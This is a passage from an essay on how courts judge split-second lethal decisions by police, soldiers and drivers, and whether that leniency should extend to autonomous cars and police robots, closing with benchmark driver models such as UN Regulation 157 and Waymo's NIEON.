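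A police officer who made the forgetful sentry's mistake would fail the test in *Graham*, which requires a mistake to be reasonable. The sentry might still be punished under national military law, which can cover carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American forces, for example, can court-martial a soldier for negligent homicide.

### The Gibraltar shootings

On 6 March 1988 soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces regiment, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar: Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. Superiors had told the soldiers that the three had brought a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button.

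According to the European Court of Human Rights, one of them, known as Soldier B, was three or four metres behind Farrell when he heard what he took to be a shout, and then gunfire to his right, where another soldier was shooting McCann. At almost the same instant, Farrell turned sharply and drew her bag across her body. Soldier B thought she was reaching for the button, and he fired. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and their parked car held no bomb. Police later found the explosives in another car, in Spain.

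In *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the soldiers were doing police work in peacetime, so the court applied human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for certain purposes, such as defending people from violence. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. Such a belief can justify a killing even if it later proves wrong. The court reasoned that a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on people who must act to protect themselves and others.

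The court nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. They had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts, without allowing that there might be no bomb or no button. And they had sent in soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

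Soldier B's belief was reasonable largely because his superiors had given him bad information. A court that looked only at the shooting would have excused him and left the error that led to Farrell's death unexamined. The ruling goes further than *Barnes*, under which American judges still assess only the officer.

The nine dissenting judges thought the majority had relied on hindsight. They pointed out that police might have lacked the evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that the suspects could then have come back with a bomb. This is a strong answer to the criticism about the arrests, but a weaker one to the criticism about the briefing, because the authorities knew at the time which of their claims were guesses. Still, telling soldiers that there may be no bomb could make them hesitate when there is one.

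The court returned to honest belief in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016). London police had killed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The judges held that they must assess the "good reasons" for a belief subjectively, from the position of the person who fired. The European test for the individual therefore depends more on honest belief than the American one does. Prosecutors charged none of the officers, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force of a health and safety offence over how it had run the operation.

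Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, explains why preparation matters so much in military law. He describes soldiers as autonomous weapons, because no training can cover every situation they will meet. Armies may still send them to fight because training and responsible command make them likely to obey the law. He applies similar reasoning to Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun on American warships. Phalanx cannot tell a lawful target from a civilian one, but a fast, low object heading for a warship at sea is very unlikely to be anything but a missile.

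### Iran Air flight 655

An aircraft is much harder to identify when it is climbing out of an airport that both airliners and fighters use. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. Aegis did not act autonomously, because the ship's captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. But he relied on computer data relayed by a crew under great pressure.

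The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the Navy's inquiry and estimated that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after hearing of a possible threat (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of his guns out of action.

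Aegis tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed and received the civilian code from its transponder, an automatic identification radio. But an operator also picked up a military code and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. He had left his equipment set to listen to the area around the Bandar Abbas airfield, so the military code probably came from another plane there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre objected to the F-14 label.

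The crew then told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, traces this to a mix-up over track numbers. The *Vincennes* had been tracking the airliner as 4474, but the computer switched it to 4131, the number another ship, USS *Sides*, was using. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer correctly described the American jet. Crowe's review, written 30 years earlier, called the altitude error the most puzzling one and said investigators could not explain it satisfactorily. By its account, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, with the airliner above 13,000 feet.

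Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate, but this does not show that the design was sound. The computer had moved a number from one aircraft to another during the fight, and the large screen did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding that information to the screen and find a way to separate crucial data from the rest.

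Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner", given the information he used, the little time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. Crowe agreed and found no culpable conduct on board. He thought a correct altitude report would probably not have changed the outcome, because the plane was flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. The crew had sent ten warnings on distress frequencies, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the airline's pilots were using.

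The commander of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had a less advanced radar but correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, because he saw it climbing and detected no signals typical of an F-14. He assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information, so he kept this to himself. His success shows that there was enough time and information to identify the aircraft correctly, but it does not prove that Rogers was careless, since Carlson was not in a gunfight.

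The inquiry's finding of prudence also depends on when the account of events begins. Cox writes that Rogers had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after they fired near his helicopter. The admiral who gave him permission to shoot at the boats did not know where Rogers was. Some fellow officers believed that Rogers had created his own predicament, the same complaint Barnes's family made about the officer on the doorsill. An inquiry modeled on *McCann* would have given much more weight to the chase.

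Nobody was punished, and Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. A superior headquarters reported an administrative censure of one person, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci directed it to withdraw the censure. The person's name is blacked out in his memo, which is included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted an officer named Lustig for not properly verifying what he told the captain. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration. Victims' families sued the government and the makers of Aegis, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) the Ninth Circuit held that neither could be liable for a wartime combat decision. In 1996 the United States agreed to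 pay the families about $62 million without admitting legal responsibility.

### How the military rules differ from the police test

Unlike a police officer, a soldier does not have to wait for a threat, and may kill an enemy fighter who is asleep or walking away, unless the fighter has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. A soldier's split-second judgment is therefore often about who a person is, rather than what that person is about to do, which is mainly what an officer has to judge. Mistaking someone's identity is especially serious in war because the victim may have done nothing threatening.

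The proportionality test weighs harm to civilians, but not to enemy fighters, against military advantage. That advantage can include the safety of the attacker's own troops, as it does in Australia's declaration, listed on Overheid.nl. Britain and France add that the duty to presume somebody a civilian does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On that view, a sentry's fear for the guard post can justify a shot despite some doubt about the target.

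The law of war permits an attack that the attacker foresees will kill bystanders, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Police law has no comparable permission. But American constitutional law offers bystanders little help, because most federal courts hold that an officer who accidentally hits a bystander has not "seized" that person under the Fourth Amendment. A victim's family may have to rely on state negligence law. European human rights law is stricter and requires the authorities to plan operations to minimise the danger to everyone nearby.

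In the United States, a local prosecutor and a civil jury, both outside the police, can judge a police shooting. Armed forces usually investigate themselves. The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, but only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Additional Protocol I also provides for an international fact-finding commission. Many states have accepted its authority in advance, but only in relation to other states that have done the same.

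The Navy's inquiry into flight 655 shows that a military investigation can correct its own side's story. Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. But according to Cox, the version first released to the public left out that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

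## Do the reasons for leniency hold for a machine?

Courts make allowances for police officers, soldiers and drivers who act in seconds, for five main reasons. People in that position have no time to think. Fear and stress affect their judgment. They have a right to protect their own lives. They must act on incomplete information. And if judges are too harsh, the next officer or driver may hesitate at the wrong moment.

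A machine has no equivalent of fear or self-defence, but it does act on incomplete information and has physical limits such as braking distance. Lack of time and the worry about hesitation still matter, but mostly for the people who design the machine.

### Fear and self-defence

In 1941 a New York court heard the case of a taxi driver whose passenger was an armed robber. The driver braked and jumped out of the moving taxi, which rolled onto the pavement and hit a mother and her two children. Their lawyer argued that the public's interest in not being hit by an unattended car outweighed the driver's right to save himself. According to *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, an article on tort law and autonomous vehicles, Justice Carlin found no negligence and wrote that the lawyer's rule would in effect repeal "the primal law of nature".

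An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to save, so Carlin's reasoning would not excuse it for hitting the same family. Software also doesn't panic. A computer can overload and a camera can fail in bright sun, but those are faults that engineers should find and fix, and they give a court no reason for sympathy.

A robotaxi with passengers is different, because the law also lets people defend others. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Lin (2016) imagines a car on a narrow cliff road that meets a school bus partly in its lane. The bus carries 28 children and a driver, and the car carries one person. If a collision gives each of the 30 people a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10, while driving off the cliff kills one person for certain. A car programmed only to minimise deaths would go over the cliff whenever the average risk of dying in a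 collision was above one in 30. Lin says that a driver might willingly make that sacrifice, but that it is another matter for a machine to make it for a passenger who never agreed.

Developers also have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Emmons (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, describes six online surveys of nearly 2,000 people, most of whom approved of cars that minimise casualties. They were much less willing to buy one when they imagined their own families inside. A court can forgive a driver who puts himself first out of terror, but a company cannot claim that excuse when it decides in an office to put its customers ahead of pedestrians. In 2017 the German government adopted guidelines under which people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Emmons takes this to mean that a car may not sacrifice people outside it to save those inside.

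### What the machine could see and do

A parked van can hide a child from a car's cameras and laser sensors as well as from a driver's eyes. Once the child appears, a car going 17 mph still needs about 12 feet to stop, even when braking hard on a dry road (at 26 feet per second squared). If the child steps out 10 feet ahead, a car that starts braking instantly will still hit her at about 7 mph.

Courts do not need a special allowance to excuse that collision, because nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible. But the same car would stop in about four feet from 10 mph, so it may still have been going too fast, even if it braked as well as it could.

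A machine's information is incomplete in different ways from a driver's. A robotaxi can look in every direction at once and measure distances in the dark, and its map may show a nearby school. But the robotaxi may fail to understand a crossing guard's wave that any driver would recognise. Judges should allow for what the sensors could not detect. They have less reason to excuse the system for misreading what the sensors did detect, since better training or testing might have prevented the mistake.

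Designers can also decide in advance how a machine should act when it is unsure. Suppose a car's software estimates a probability p that an object is a child. Let M be the harm of failing to brake for a real child, and F the harm of braking hard for nothing, which might cause a rear-end crash. Braking is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If failing to brake for a child is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p is above 1%. Although p depends on what the sensors detect at the scene, the developers' choices determine how the car weighs the two harms. In a trained system, nobody may have written down the ratio between them, but tests of the system's behaviour will show roughly what it is.

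### Time to think

A computer can repeat its calculations many times in a second, but it may still lack the time to get a better view or slow down, so some time pressure remains. However, its developer has had months to think about priorities and ask for advice, which a person in an emergency has no chance to do.

Lin gives the example of a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge the driver, because the swerve was a forced reaction without forethought or bad intent. Lin writes that the programmer and manufacturer of an autonomous car do not have "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". They decide without an urgent time limit, so they must make better decisions than a surprised driver would.

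The argument is convincing for situations that a careful team would have considered, such as an animal in the road. It is weaker for strange combinations of events. Engineers with a year to prepare can study thousands of scenes, but the one that leads to a death may not be among them.

### The sudden emergency doctrine

Accident law has its own allowance for split-second decisions, the sudden emergency doctrine. In November 1990 Elmo Knutson was driving in Phoenix when a car came out of a shopping centre and headed towards him in his lane. He accelerated and swerved left across the double yellow line, where he hit Bruce Myhaver's pickup and seriously injured Myhaver. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find Knutson not negligent if he had reacted reasonably to an emergency he had not carelessly caused, even if they could now think of a better response. The jurors cleared him,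 and the Supreme Court of Arizona upheld the result in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997). The court found no evidence that Knutson had been careless beforehand, and thought his swerve was probably a reflex.

The doctrine still requires drivers to act as a reasonable person would in the circumstances, which include the emergency. The Arizona judges quoted the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which says that someone who must choose quickly has "no time to make an accurate forecast" of the results. A court quoted in *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* said such decisions rest largely on "impulse or instinct".

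A driver cannot use the emergency doctrine if their own carelessness caused the emergency. For example, a driver who brakes perfectly when a cyclist appears can still be liable for speeding. Accident law therefore has a clear answer to the question about self-created danger that the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Barnes*.

Drivers must also expect some emergencies. The Arizona judges quoted a leading textbook's statement that a driver who sees a child on the kerb may have to anticipate a sudden dash into the street. In an earlier case about a sixteen-year-old skateboarder, they had rejected a jury instruction to the contrary. But drivers do not have to foresee everything. In *Shiver v. Laramee*, a 2018 California case summarised on Justia, the court held that a driver with the right of way did not have to foresee that cars joining a freeway would merge unsafely and then slam on their brakes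 in front of him.

A child coming out from a line of cars at school drop-off time is much more like the child on the kerb. A judge might well have refused to give the emergency instruction even for a human driver in a case like Santa Monica.

Some judges think the doctrine is unnecessary. Mississippi, Hawaii and Nebraska had abandoned the instruction by the time of the Arizona ruling. Arizona kept it for rare cases, although Chief Justice Zlaket wanted to abolish it. He argued that drivers are not negligent for failing to anticipate what nobody could expect, so jurors do not need a separate instruction to reach that result.

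A developer would have trouble using the sudden emergency doctrine. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025), requires defendants to prove that a sudden and unexpected emergency occurred, that they did not cause it, and that they acted as a reasonably careful person would have. The notes cite a ruling that the only relevant emergency is the one the defendant faced, but an engineer who finished the software six months earlier faced none. Another ruling they cite limits the doctrine to danger so sudden that it takes away the driver's "power of using reasonable judgment", which does not happen to software.

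*Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law* (Wu, 2020) considers a manufacturer that deliberately programs what it believes is an ethical response to a crash. Wu, a lawyer, concludes that the defences of sudden emergency, necessity and self-defence would not protect the company, and that only special legislation or regulation could.

A company that both builds and operates its cars has a better argument. If a court treats the company as the driver, the company can argue that the car's emergency was also the company's. The court should then apply the doctrine's warning against hindsight, which is as fair to a company as to a person, but make no allowance for lost judgment. This argument would not help if the car could only brake, because the California notes say that judges should not give the instruction unless at least two courses of action were available after the danger appeared.

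### Is a programmed response premeditated?

Some writers argue that a programmed killing is worse than a driver's mistake because somebody planned it. Emmons points out that engineers who program a car's responses in advance also determine the outcomes in advance. She asks whether a car that kills one person to save five has therefore committed a premeditated killing. In a radio interview, according to a transcript posted by Stanford CIS, Stanford Law School's internet research centre, Lin said that a driver's reflex is an accident, while programming a car means "pre-scripting the accident". In an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*, Lin wrote that premeditation is "the difference between manslaughter and murder".

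Lin's best example is a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind. The car is programmed to avoid collisions, so it turns right and saves its passenger from whiplash. The truck drives through the space the car has left and kills two of the children. Lin says this could count as premeditated homicide if the programmer intended the result, or as gross negligence if the programmer never considered it.

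The programmer may be guilty of neither murder nor gross negligence. They may have considered the risk and made a defensible compromise, or missed a case that other careful engineers would also have missed. Gross negligence normally requires much more than failing to think of something. Murder usually requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and an engineer who ranks possible harms does not want anyone to die. Similarly, people don't call it murder when governments raise speed limits knowing that more people will die as a result.

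Still, some developers have made choices that look like Lin's script. Emmons quotes Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's research lab, as saying in 2014 that if a car could not escape a collision, "it would go for the smaller thing". By 2016 Google said that its cars would try hardest to avoid unprotected people such as pedestrians, and then other moving objects. Each rule is a deliberate decision about who bears the risk, so a court can fairly ask the company to defend it without the leniency given to a driver's reflex.

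The usual reply, made in Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys*, is that modern cars make a sequence of decisions in changing and uncertain conditions rather than a single choice between two certain deaths. A car may slow a little because a shadow might be a pedestrian, then slow more or speed up as it becomes clearer what the shadow is.

Training also makes it harder to say that anyone planned the result. Developers choose examples of driving and a way to score results, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the system until it scores well. No engineer can reliably work out how the car will respond to a particular child by reading those numbers. Marchant and Bazzi say in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that such systems may behave unexpectedly in situations that were not in their training, and that no manufacturer can anticipate every situation.

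But the same article explains why this may not help much in court. Marchant and Bazzi imagine a car that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon in the background for a green light. The manufacturer could truthfully say that nobody foresaw the balloon. They think a jury would probably hold it liable anyway, because it sold a car it knew might behave dangerously in unexpected situations.

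What the developer knew about the type of failure is more useful evidence than its general awareness that something unexpected may happen one day, which every driver shares. Suppose that it simulated 10,000 cases of children running into the road and the car hit the child in 40 of them. By releasing the car, the developer accepted a 0.4% collision rate in those conditions, although it did not choose to hit any particular child. If 30 of the 40 collisions happened beside large parked vehicles, it also knew where the car was weak, and it should have to explain why it did not make the car slow down there. That decision was not made in a split second, although it would also be wrong to call it premeditated.

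Developers can also limit how much they try to decide in advance. In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, Smith suggests giving weight to general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accepting that they will sometimes fail. A company could defend such rules more easily than a ranking of victims, but it would still have to show that they worked well in ordinary dangerous situations.

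### Who hesitates?

Judges worry that officers who fear lawsuits will fail to act. With an autonomous car, the developer is the one who fears lawsuits, and may design the car not to act. In *Crashing Into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) discusses a case devised by Lin in which a person is driving and is about to hit five pedestrians. The car can take control and swerve, but it will then kill one other pedestrian. Gurney argues that only the driver is responsible for the five deaths if the car does nothing, but the manufacturer is responsible for the one death if it swerves. Manufacturers therefore have an "enormous incentive" to program their cars not to intervene.

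The incentive exists but is probably weaker than this. Once other manufacturers sell cars that intervene safely, an injured person can argue that a car without the feature has a defective design. The incentive is also strongest when a person is driving, because a robotaxi company has no driver to blame for doing nothing.

The larger danger may be that companies keep useful machines off the road. Marchant and Bazzi compare autonomous cars with vaccines, which lawsuits were driving off the American market until Congress intervened in 1986. They explain that under product law, a manufacturer generally cannot excuse harming one person by showing that its product protects people overall.

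Society may therefore have a good reason to protect developers from some lawsuits. But that reason concerns money and public safety, and a legislature can address it openly by capping damages or setting up a compensation fund. Courts don't have to judge the car's last-second decision more favorably than it deserves. Developers can also measure hesitation, which police chiefs can hardly do, by replaying thousands of recorded scenes and counting how often the car brakes too late and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

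### Police robots

A police robot makes the problem harder, because officers may lawfully use deadly force and much of the law's leniency towards them depends on the danger they face. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and wounded others. Police cornered him in a college building, negotiated with him for hours, and then sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive, which they detonated beside him. It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

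People controlled the robot, and they had more than a split second to decide. Dallas's police chief, David Brown, said his officers worked out the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. He defended it on the grounds that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger, and Johnson had just shown how dangerous he was. But the robot gave police options besides storming the room or leaving him alone. They could have considered sending it in with tear gas or a camera. They could also have considered waiting longer, though that carried a risk because Johnson had claimed to have planted bombs.

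Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, notes in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that the rules on police force assume a human officer who may be hurt or killed. It is unclear when deadly force is reasonable if a robot takes the officer's place. Suppose a frightened man points a gun at a police robot in an empty warehouse. An officer in the same position could probably shoot him lawfully, but the robot would be protecting only itself, and the police department could replace it.

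The formula for braking shows how much this matters. Let W be the harm of killing a harmless person and D the harm of failing to stop a real attacker. If p is the probability that the person is an attacker, shooting does less expected harm than holding fire only when p is greater than W/(W + D). If the attacker would kill one officer, and both lives count equally, the threshold is 50%. If the attacker would only destroy a robot, and W is 99 times D, the threshold is 99%. The law does not use such numbers, and even 50% would be a very low standard for killing someone. But with any sensible figures, the threshold would rise steeply when the attacker threatens only a machine.

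Existing law supports this conclusion. *Garner* and California's statute both require a danger to people, so a threat to a robot would not be enough under either. But there is a case for shooting if the man in the warehouse turns his gun on a hostage, because the robot then has as little time as an officer would, and the hostage could die if it waits.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin also thought that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He gave the crew of the *Vincennes* as an example.

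Self-sacrifice is the most convincing part of Arkin's argument because it requires little intelligence, only a rule against firing to save the machine. His hope that robots won't be misled by expectations is less secure. A trained system can also be strongly biased towards what was common in its training data. If it was trained on many examples of men with guns and few of men with phones, it may make the officer's mistake more often, even when it has time to wait.

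If robots do become more accurate, courts may expect more restraint from them. Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder* notes that the law does not require officers to aim for a suspect's leg, because people full of adrenaline cannot rely on hitting it. That excuse for killing would not apply to a robot that could reliably disable someone. Such a robot might also have met the standard that divided the judges in the Hernandez case, by stopping after the fourth shot and checking whether Hernandez was still a threat. The department would have to show that the robot could recognise a fall and, if the robot fired again without recognising one, explain why it was designed to fire again so soon.

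American rules on armed robots are patchy. Since 2018, federal law has forbidden flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones. California police departments must get an elected local body to approve their policies on military equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, but they reversed the decision a week later after protests. That autumn, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but this does not bind police departments that attach weapons themselves.

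These rules mainly concern whether police may arm a robot, and give little guidance on how to judge an autonomous one afterwards. If a department let a robot decide when to fire, the people who set its firing rules would have had time to consider other options. A court could treat them much as the European judges treated the planners in *McCann*, without the allowance made for Soldier B, who had only a few seconds to decide.

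### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v. B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a cryptocurrency dispute, Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when a program acts alone. It looked mainly at what the programmer knew. Few other appeal courts have considered the question.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. On 19 April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange's own pricing program off from outside market data, which left few offers on the exchange. Quoine's system wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as unable to cover their debts, and began buying the currency Ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program also lacked enough market data, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one Ether, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. The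 programs completed the trades without human involvement, and Quoine cancelled them the next day.

B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority asked whether Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, knew at any time between writing it and the trades that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be doing so by mistake, and whether he meant to exploit this. They found that he had chosen the price as a precaution for when market data ran short, and ruled that Quoine had broken its contract.

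Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The case concerned a contract, so it does not settle how to judge a death. The program involved was also deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same data. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and left open how the law should treat a machine that might be said to have a mind of its own.

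A trained system may have no equivalent of Boonen. Hundreds of people may have chosen the data, the scoring and the tests, and perhaps none of them thought about the situation in which somebody died. A court that looked for one guilty mind could find nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. It would do better to ask what the organisation as a whole knew, from tests and earlier incidents, about how the system behaved.

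The majority's time frame would be useful here because it runs until the event itself, and a developer's knowledge grows after release. In Austin, Waymo may not have known when it trained its system that its cars would pass stopped school buses, but it knew after the school district complained. Mance's approach would also test the machine's response against what a reasonable person would have concluded from the data the machine had at the time.

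Under either approach, a court should consider both what the developer knew and what reasonable testing would have revealed. A company that ran fewer tests would know less about its system's failures, so it could more easily plead ignorance if only its actual knowledge counted.

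## Whom or what should the machine be compared with?

Testing can show how a system behaves, but a court still has to decide how well it should have behaved. The court could compare the machine with an ordinary reasonable driver, a careful and competent one, a driver who never looks away from the road, another automated system, or the best system that engineers could feasibly have built. Regulators and companies have turned some of these into benchmark drivers, which are real or modelled drivers whose performance they compare with the machine's. The choice can decide a case, because a system may do better than one benchmark and worse than another in the same collision.

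### An invented example

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). The car slows at 7 m/s² once it starts braking. All the figures are invented, and the example is not a reconstruction of any real crash. The speed at impact, v, follows from

v² = v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t)

where v₀ is the approach speed, a the rate of braking, d the distance to the pedestrian and t the delay before braking starts. The car covers v₀t metres during the delay, so only the rest of the distance is left for braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres before it brakes and has 3.5 metres left. That gives v² = 57.8 − 48.7, or about 9, so the car hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s, which is about 7 mph.

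| Driver | Approach speed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 17 mph | 0.2 s | Hits at about 7 mph |
| Alert person | 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits at about 14 mph |
| Slower person | 17 mph | 1 s | Hits at 17 mph, before braking |
| Alert person who slowed down earlier | 12 mph | 0.5 s | Stops about 0.3 m short |
| Automated car that slowed down earlier | 15 mph | 0.2 s | Stops about 0.4 m short |

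The automated car does far better than either human driver who approached at 17 mph. But the driver who approached at 12 mph would not have hit the pedestrian, despite taking more than twice as long as the car to react. The verdict therefore depends on the approach speed of the driver used for comparison, as well as that driver's reaction time.

### Careful and competent drivers

The reasonable driver in negligence law is an ideal rather than an average driver, and never drinks before driving or reads messages at the wheel, as many real drivers do. Jurors fill in the details from their own experience. This standard works tolerably well for judging a person, but an engineer cannot test software against it.

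Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for humans, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. In draft principles published on 17 June, the government proposed to set the standard for automated vehicles at exactly that level (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, gave 9 September as the closing date for comments and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027.

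Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher one. The department agreed with the companies and added that a stricter rule could delay cars that would save lives. But "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either, and the department admits that no clear definition emerged from the responses.

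The draft describes behaviour rather than a reaction time. A self-driving car should predict hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and take particular care around children and others at risk. The car in the invented example could fail that test for passing at 17 mph, no matter how quickly it braked. The principles are mainly for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but the department thinks ministers could also use them after a collision to judge what happened and decide on sanctions. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a more concrete benchmark for motorway systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

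The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. But it wants any comparison with human drivers to use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places, rather than an average that includes drunk drivers.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

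UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives the competent and careful driver a reaction time. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to separate preventable situations, in which the system should avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

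Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the main model handles a cut-in, when a car from the next lane moves in front. The modelled driver notices the move only once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their current speeds. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers about 31 metres during the 1.15 seconds before it starts to slow.

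Olleja and his colleagues tested the model on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. They removed each real driver's braking from the recording and let the model respond instead. In the 34 cases where the model braked, it did so later than the real driver 27 times, and its median delay relative to the real drivers was half a second. It also crashed in three cases where the real drivers had avoided a crash.

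All three crashes involved a car that cut in quickly. A person can see that a fast cut-in is more urgent, but the model always waits 1.15 seconds. The regulation's other model, which predicts the paths of nearby cars, had no crashes. But it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the real drivers, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

The researchers used only near-crashes and left out distracted drivers, so the sample favoured people who had avoided a crash. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and nobody had selected them for skill. A model of a careful and competent driver should at least match them. A regulator who used the slower model could excuse a machine for a crash that ordinary people avoid, and one who used the more cautious model could blame a machine for a crash that no sensible driver would have foreseen.

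### Waymo's always attentive driver

The model Waymo used to defend its car's braking in Santa Monica represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. The company calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, acknowledges that nobody drives so consistently.

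NIEON has no fixed reaction time. An older approach gave drivers standard times, such as about 0.7 seconds for an event they expected and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, also from Waymo, objected that real response times depend heavily on the situation. Under their method, an analyst marks the moment when another road user first does something surprising (T₁) and the moment when the need to act has become clear (T₂). The model then uses a straight-line formula:

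response time = intercept + slope × (T₂ − T₁)

The researchers fitted the line to recordings of drivers who were looking at the road. The model responds slowly when the gap between T₁ and T₂ is long, as when a van edges out of a side street, and quickly when the gap is short, as when a child runs into the road.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo can make its NIEON benchmark stricter by lowering the intercept, which is like choosing a quicker group of drivers. The company uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Once the modelled driver responds, braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. This makes the benchmark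 harder to beat, because a real driver has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing the result.

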